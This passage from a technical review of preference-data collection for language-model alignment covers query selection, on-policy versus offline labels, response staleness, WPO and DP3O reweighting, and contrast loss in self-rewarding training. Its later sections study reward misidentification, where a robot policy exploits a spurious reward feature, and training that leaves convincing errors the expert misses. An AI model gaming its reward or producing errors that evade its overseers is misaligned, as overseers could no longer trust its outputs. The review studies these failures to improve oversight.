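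Selection may also work better if the responses in the pool vary widely in quality. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 30 models and had a judge label one pair per prompt. Starting from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, they used the pairs to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gains in points, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

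| Pair chosen for each prompt | Policy | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two responses that both seem best | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| One that seems best, one that seems worst | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Always Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-0.6B | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain comparison was worse than choosing at random for the policy. It was slightly better for the evaluator, but by a margin that Melikidze and colleagues consider noise. Choosing comparisons with a large gap in quality nearly tripled the policy's gain. The two-stage rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* also favours large gaps, but one policy's responses to a prompt probably differ much less in quality than those of 30 models. This fits the idea that an on-policy pool leaves less room for selection to help, although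 the two experiments estimated quality differently.

Reasoning problems may be another favourable case. In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) ran four rounds of selection on the policy's own solutions. On GSM8K, a policy that started at 23.5% reached 34.6% with random queries, 36.6% with high-entropy queries, and 39.4% with a mixture of entropy and confidence much like the two-stage rule.

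The paper's own method reached 43.6%. It treats the policy's most frequent final answer as correct and asks the expert about problems on which the answers disagree. The policy labels many of the remaining pairs itself and writes new problems, so the choice of queries explains only part of the gain. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the method scored 8.5% after the first round, while random queries scored 11.4%.

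*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives some theoretical reason to expect such mixed results. Its bound on the number of labels depends on the particular problem, while earlier guarantees mostly covered the worst case.

### Searching for rare scores

Selection could also help with class imbalance by finding responses with rare scores, but nobody knows a response's score until the expert judges it. K-center selection finds rare scores only if they come with unusual features. It might pick out an answer that breaks off halfway, but a fluent false explanation of why ice floats could have nearly the same features as a true one.

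A developer can search for bad responses more directly by training a rough evaluator on a few random queries, then asking the expert to judge the responses it scores lowest. Suppose 5% of the policy's responses are bad, and the lowest-scoring 10% of responses include 60% of the bad ones. Then about 300 of every 1,000 of these low scorers would be bad, compared with about 50 of every 1,000 responses chosen at random.

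But the expert would never see the other 40% of the bad responses, the ones the rough evaluator overrates. The evaluator is also most likely to choose these when it later picks the best response to each prompt. Xu and colleagues address a similar gap by reserving part of the budget for certain problems on which the policy's answers agree. These are the problems that look unlike the ones the expert has confirmed the policy solved.

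Searching for bad responses also changes the proportion of bad responses in the evaluator's training data. In the example, bad responses make up 30% of that data but only 5% of what the evaluator will score, so it overestimates the odds that a response is bad by a factor of about eight. Correcting the odds would not be enough, because the bad responses in the training data are mostly kinds that were easy to flag.

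A compromise is to use half the query budget on randomly chosen responses. That would yield about 175 bad responses, including about ten that the rough evaluator missed. Every response would also have a known chance of selection, so the developer could restore the original proportions by giving each unflagged response 11 times the weight of a flagged one. No weighting could do this if all the queries went to flagged responses, because the sample would contain no unflagged ones.

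Melikidze and colleagues' results suggest that including poor responses helps an evaluator. Rules that paired two strong responses produced worse evaluators than random pairing, while rules that paired a strong response with a weak one produced better evaluators. However, always comparing the same strong model with the same weak one produced the worst evaluator, which the researchers attribute to a lack of diversity. The evaluator may also have learned to recognise which model wrote a response.

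## What does on-policy querying cost, and does its advantage last?

The expert can judge seed data at any time, even before training begins, but can judge on-policy responses only after the policy has generated them. If there are several rounds, the expert must judge each batch and the policy must be updated before it generates the next. Suppose people need two days to judge a batch of any size, and generation and training take another day. One round then takes three days and ten rounds take a month, even if the total number of judgements is the same. A language model judges much faster, so price matters more than time. In one *D2PO* experiment, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) paid $60 for 500 GPT-4 judgements, or 12 cents each.

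### Spreading a budget over several rounds

Chen and colleagues spent their whole budget on the starting policy's responses. D2PO, short for discriminator-guided DPO, keeps part of it for later ones:

1. The policy and a separate reward model, the evaluator, both train on 1,600 labelled pairs.
2. The policy writes two responses to each new prompt, the evaluator marks the better one, and the policy takes a DPO step on the pair.
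3. At regular intervals, the expert judges a small share of the recent pairs, usually those with the closest evaluator scores. These verdicts update both the evaluator and the policy.

The evaluator is trained only on the expert's judgments, never on its own predictions. Singhal and colleagues also tried using the policy's implied reward as the evaluator, which meant that the evaluator was trained on its own predictions. With this change, training failed to converge on two of their four artificial tasks but gave the best result on a third.

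The table compares the standard version's results on those tasks with those of online DPO that trained only on the expert's verdicts and made four passes over each batch.

| The policy's task | Expert's verdicts during training | Evaluator's labels | D2PO compared with online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use many different nouns | 1,000 | 16,000 | Reached the top reward sooner |
| Use words from a list of 30 | 4,000 | 64,000 | Higher reward |
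| Write text that a larger model finds likelier than a smaller one does | 2,000 | 64,000 | Higher reward |
| Solve arithmetic step by step | 2,000 | 32,000 | No clear gain |

Methods that spent the same total budget before training did much worse than either.

The researchers also measured how an evaluator's accuracy changes as the policy changes, which Chen and colleagues did not. One evaluator learned from 50,000 labels collected before training. As training went on, it agreed less and less with the true reward on the policy's current responses, and at some points it was right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The D2PO evaluator had at most 5,600 labels but stayed better than chance and sometimes became more accurate.

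These tasks probably exaggerate the shift, because a policy rewarded for packing nouns into 50 tokens soon stops writing ordinary text. In a chat experiment with Llama-2-7B, fresh labels improved the evaluator's accuracy less than in these tasks, and mainly early in training. With 500 online judgements, D2PO increased the expert's reward more than online DPO did, but the AlpacaEval2 results showed no consistent pattern.

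### How old can a response be?

A developer can shorten the wait by training the policy on slightly old responses while it generates new ones. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how much the age of the responses matters. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with a fixed reward model as the evaluator. The policy generated N batches of responses and was then updated once per batch, so when N was 64, the last update used responses generated 63 updates earlier.

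With PPO, the policy did best when N was 1, nearly as well when N was 2, and worse as N rose further. Old responses seemed mainly to slow training, since policies that had drifted equally far from the starting policy had similar win rates whatever N was. Old responses hurt online DPO least, and it was the only method that still learned reasonably well when N was 64. Imitating the better of two responses did not work as well, so the researchers suspect that DPO's contrast between winner and loser makes it robust. Old responses also hurt larger policies less, but larger reward models did not help.

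They then used separate processors for generation and training, so the policy always trained on responses from one update earlier. A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained this way beat human-written responses in 57.2% of comparisons, the same rate as a policy trained on fresh responses, and training took 38% less time. On GSM8K, a one-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% with the delay and 52.2% without it, and training time fell from 218 minutes to 129 with the delay.

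Some reinforcement learning methods correct for the age of responses by weighting each one by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. With old responses, a few of these weights can become very large. If one response in a batch of 100 has a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the batch is only about as informative as four equally weighted responses, so its effective sample size is about four. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a drop in effective sample size predicts noisy updates. Its remedy, which includes lowering the learning rate when the effective sample size drops, kept training stable with responses up to 128 steps old.

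*Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) recommends refreshing the model that generates the responses every one to four updates if the loss assumes on-policy data. But *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method designed for old data equalled or beat GRPO, a popular on-policy algorithm, on competition mathematics and programming, and needed fewer samples.

These results concern the age of the responses that the policy trains on, not how long an expert's verdict remains useful for training an evaluator. Noukhovitch and colleagues kept their reward model fixed, so a summary received the same score however old it was. The falling accuracy in the D2PO experiments is better evidence of how long verdicts remain useful. Together, the results suggest that a developer can overlap generation and training with little loss in performance but still needs new verdicts.

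### Giving old pairs new weights

Weighted preference optimization, or WPO, needs neither new responses nor new verdicts. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, start with ordinary preference pairs and multiply the DPO loss for each by

w(x, y_w) · w(x, y_l), where w(x, y) = exp( (1/|y|) · Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t) )

Here y_t is a token in the response, y_<t is the text before it, and |y| is the number of tokens. The weight w is therefore the geometric mean of the probabilities the current policy gives the tokens. If this mean is 0.6 for both responses in one pair and 0.3 for both in another, the first pair counts four times as much. The weights change as the policy does, but training does not try to increase them directly.

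The idea comes from a thought experiment in which the policy repeatedly generates pairs and the developer keeps only those already labeled in the dataset. Pairs the policy is likely to write would turn up more often, and the weights reproduce this difference in frequency. Averaging over tokens departs from the exact calculation, but without it, long responses would have almost no weight.

The simple weight is still too low for typical responses to open-ended prompts. If ten words fit equally well at some point, whichever one the response uses has a probability of only 0.1. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point. Here the average is also 0.1, so the ratio is 1. If the policy instead gives one word a 90% chance and another 10%, the average is 0.82, and choosing the unlikely word gives a ratio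 of only 0.12.

The WPO experiments used UltraFeedback's existing pairs and a new dataset. For the new dataset, the starting policy wrote five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a sixth and scored all six. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval2 win rates, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Training pairs | Policy | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B | 20.6 ± 0.7 | 24.4 ± 1.4 |
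| UltraFeedback | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 28.2 ± 0.5 | 33.8 ± 1.3 |
| New responses and scores | Mistral-7B | 37.9 ± 1.2 | 42.0 ± 1.7 |
| New responses and scores | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 44.2 ± 1.2 | 45.8 ± 1.3 |

Reweighting the old pairs added about four to six points, while the new data added 16 or 17 points even with ordinary DPO. Some of the larger gain probably came from GPT-4 Turbo's responses and scores, so it can't be credited to on-policy data alone. But reweighting did not replace new data here, and it can't add examples of mistakes that the old pairs lack.

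WPO needs only the current policy's probabilities, so, unlike the correction for reward models described earlier, it works even when people wrote the responses. But it adjusts the policy's training, so it does not update an old evaluator.

### Distilling the evaluator's preferences

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) question whether fresh responses explain the whole advantage of training in rounds. The version of iterative DPO they study fits an evaluator to a fixed preference dataset, then uses that evaluator to label new responses in every round. The evaluator cannot contain more information about preferences than the dataset, yet the resulting policy outperforms one trained with DPO on the dataset directly.

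They attribute part of the difference to how the two methods represent preferences. Offline DPO represents them only through changes in the policy's probabilities, while a separate evaluator learns to score each response. In experiments on HH-RLHF with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, both started from the same fine-tuned policy. The separate evaluator judged generated responses more accurately and estimated preference probabilities better.

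Their method, DP3O, transfers those probabilities to the policy without generating new responses. Ordinary DPO treats every winner as better with certainty. DP3O also uses the evaluator's estimate q of the chance that it is better, with a loss of the form

−[ q · log σ(z) + (1 − q) · log σ(−z) ]

where z is the expression inside the sigmoid in the DPO loss. If q is 1, this is ordinary DPO. If q is 0.7, the loss is lowest when the policy implies a 70% preference, so training stops pushing the two responses apart at that point. The method can mix q with the original label in case the evaluator is wrong.

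Zhang and colleagues report that DP3O performs about as well as iterative DPO with about 42% less training time. But their iterative method does not query the expert again after the first dataset. The comparison therefore suggests that distillation can sometimes replace repeated sampling, but it does not show whether distillation can replace repeated queries. Because DP3O's evaluator labels only existing pairs, it is less exposed to distribution shift, but it also never labels the policy's new mistakes.

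### When the responses grow alike

On-policy queries tend to become less informative as the policy improves, even when money and time are plentiful. Suppose 50% of the starting policy's responses are acceptable. Four independent responses to a prompt will then all be acceptable about 6% of the time. If the policy improves until 95% are acceptable, this rises to 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so roughly four prompts in five yield no unacceptable response to put in a preference pair.

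The evaluator's training data also become imbalanced again, this time toward the policy's good responses instead of good seed responses. Among 1,500 randomly chosen responses, the expert would have found about 750 unacceptable ones at the start but would now find about 75. The data still match the current policy's distribution, but they contain few examples of its remaining mistakes.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of contrast in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds on pairs of responses that the model generated and judged itself. GPT-4o-mini then scored the winners and losers. Over the rounds, the gap between their scores shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two responses became more alike.

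Their explanation starts from the DPO update for one pair, which is proportional to

β · (1 − σ(z)) · [ ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ]

Each ∇ term is the change in the policy's parameters that would most quickly make that response more likely. If the responses are nearly the same, so are these changes, and subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing. The size of the difference is provably at most a constant times the distance between the responses' internal representations. This is only an upper limit, but it shows why the policy learns very little from two near-paraphrases.

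The expert's verdicts also become less reliable as the reward gap between responses shrinks. If the gap falls from 1.8 to 0.2, the better response's chance of winning falls from 86% to 55% under the Bradley-Terry formula. By a common statistical standard, the number of verdicts needed to establish a preference then rises from about eight to about 400. Nadagouda and colleagues also treat comparisons of nearly identical items as ambiguous and expect people to answer them with little confidence.

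The policy kept improving as the gap narrowed. Its AlpacaEval2 win rate, not adjusted for length, rose from 6.0% to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% over the four rounds. The measured gap may also have narrowed partly because the policy got worse at telling its responses apart, which would leave less difference between its chosen winners and losers. An external judge would separate the two causes better, but Wang and colleagues report the narrowing only for the self-judging policy.

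### More samples, older losers and finer scores

The most direct remedy is to sample more responses per prompt. If 95% of responses are acceptable, 16 samples include an unacceptable one for 56% of prompts, and raising that to 90% of prompts takes 45 samples. If 99% are acceptable, it takes 230. Scoring the extra samples takes little compute, but the policy still has to generate them, and they add little on prompts that it almost never gets wrong.

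Noukhovitch and colleagues found a smaller increase useful, from two sampled summaries to four. Training on the best and worst of the four doubled the reward gap. The policy then reached the same win rate in half as many updates, but it drifted further from the starting policy.

Older responses can also restore the contrast between winners and losers. Wang and colleagues have both the current policy and the starting policy write seven responses to each prompt. The current policy's best response is the winner, and the worst response from either policy is the loser, which keeps the losers from improving along with the winners. After four rounds, the policy trained this way had a win rate of 29.1%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. After adjusting for length, the rates were 25.7% and 19.9%.

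The full method also trains a temporary copy of the policy on these pairs and uses the copy's responses as winners when they score higher. This brought the length-adjusted rate to 27.9% in two rounds, with about the same computation as four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The gain was much smaller for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose rate rose from 35.6% to 38.7%. The full method still beat ordinary self-rewarding when a separate model judged the responses.

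Taking losers from an older policy recreates one of the problems of pairing a stronger model with a weaker one. If the newer policy is wordier, for instance, winners will tend to be longer than losers, and training can reward length itself. The full method's responses were about 10% longer on average than those from ordinary self-rewarding.

A similar loss of contrast occurs in reinforcement learning. GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, so a group with identical rewards provides no training signal. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes ARPO, which adds stored responses to fresh ones so that fewer groups have identical rewards, and RePO, which chooses old responses by how recent they are and how much reward they earned.

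An existing dataset can also fill the gaps. For their new dataset, Zhou and colleagues required a high-scoring winner and a loser at least one point lower, and dropped prompts without such a pair. Adding UltraFeedback's pairs for those prompts raised WPO's win rate from 42.0% to 43.1% for Mistral and from 45.8% to 48.6% for Llama-3. Ties may explain only part of this gain, because a prompt could also be dropped when none of its responses was good enough.

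The remaining option is to improve the scoring. The five-point scale in the self-rewarding experiments can't record improvement beyond a 5. Once most responses meet the standard of "helpful and correct", a developer could replace it with a stricter one, or ask the expert to compare responses directly, which prevents ties better than a finer scale does. But no scoring method helps when two responses are equally good.

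### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose the policy gives dangerously wrong medical advice in one response out of 100,000. The chance that 1,700 random on-policy queries include an example is 1.7%. Even the 67,200 responses in Chen and colleagues' largest pool would include one only about half the time. The developer would need about 300,000 queries to have a 95% chance of showing the expert at least one example. At that rate of failure, a service that writes ten million responses a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

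An evaluator can narrow the search, but not enough. If it flagged 99% of these failures and only 1% of other responses, then among a million responses it would flag about ten failures and 10,000 harmless responses. The expert would still have to judge about 1,000 flagged responses to find each failure.

Some rare failures become common during training, and on-policy queries can then find them. If the evaluator overrates such a response by one point relative to all others and β is 0.1, the optimal policy under the evaluator multiplies the odds of that response by e^10, or about 22,000. The failure then rises from 0.001% of responses to about 18%. In the next round, 100 random queries would include about 18 examples, which the expert could use to correct the evaluator, whereas a process that stopped querying after the first round would miss them.

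A failure that the evaluator neither rewards nor penalises stays rare, so the developer has to look for it deliberately. People or another model can write prompts to provoke it. If these prompts raise its frequency to one response in 50, 300 queries should produce about six examples. A failure might also appear only on a kind of prompt missing from the pool, in which case sampling from the pool will never find it.

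Off-policy data, such as another model's known failures or bad responses written on purpose, can show the evaluator a mistake that the expert has not yet seen the policy make. Nadagouda and colleagues construct the comparison that should be most informative instead of searching a pool for it. They tested this on artificial data, a fixed set of text summaries and the settings of a simulated robot, so it is unclear how well it would work for a language model's rare mistakes. Invented failures also bring back the risk of distribution shift.

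### High test accuracy and a failed policy

A reward model can also score well on its accuracy test and still reward the wrong behavior. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. They then trained one policy with each learned reward and another with the true reward.

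| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Policy's success, learned reward | Policy's success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each reward model scored its own failed policy above the successful one, so the policy had found what the model rewarded.

In the feeding task, a robot moves a spoon toward a person's mouth. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approaches from the front, where ranking spoon positions by distance to the mouth gives the same order as ranking them along a front-to-back line. The model learned the position along that line instead of the distance, so the robot earned more reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. The spoon also approached from the front in the test examples, so they could not reveal the mistake.

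The number of comparisons may overstate how varied the data were. Comparing every pair among 324 recorded attempts would give exactly 52,326 comparisons, so each model may have seen only a few hundred attempts. Penalizing the policy for leaving the training data made it perform even worse.

All these preferences came from a fixed dataset. Asking the expert to judge the policy's own attempts would probably help in the feeding task, because the spoon would appear behind the head in the next round and the expert would reject it. Tien and colleagues say that repeated queries may reduce some of the problems but warn that missing information is harder to fix. When they removed information about the food from the reward model's input, the resulting policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had that information.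 The information mattered mainly for the reward model, because a policy without it still succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained with the true reward.

A language-model evaluator can have the same problem. Suppose the expert checks whether a cited article exists, but the evaluator receives only the response. More queries may teach the evaluator how genuine citations usually look, but it still can't reliably reject a convincing fake citation without a way to look up the article.

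### When the expert is wrong

On-policy queries provide the expert's opinion of the policy's current responses, so they can't correct the expert's mistakes. Random mistakes are easier to deal with than systematic ones. If an expert is wrong 10% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority of 11 verdicts on the same pair will be wrong only about three times in 10,000. Without such repetition, even random mistakes can harm the policy. Tien and colleagues simulated several kinds of unreliable expert, including one that gave the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high, but the resulting policies performed much worse.

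Asking again does not help if the expert consistently makes the same mistake, as the human judges in Ziegler and colleagues' study did when they rewarded copying.

Training can also leave the policy with mistakes that are harder for the expert to notice. Suppose 1,000 responses contain 100 obvious errors and 100 convincing ones, and the expert catches 95% of the obvious errors but only 20% of the convincing ones. If training reduces each kind in proportion to how often the expert catches it, 5 obvious and 80 convincing errors remain. The expert now catches about a quarter of the errors, compared with 58% at the start. The apparent error rate has fallen from 11.5% to 2.1%, while the true rate has fallen only from 20% to 8.5%.

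More queries to the same expert would not reveal the difference. The developer needs a check that doesn't rely on the expert's impression, such as a known answer, a search for the cited source or a specialist with more time. In this example, checking 100 of the responses the expert accepted would uncover six or seven errors on average.
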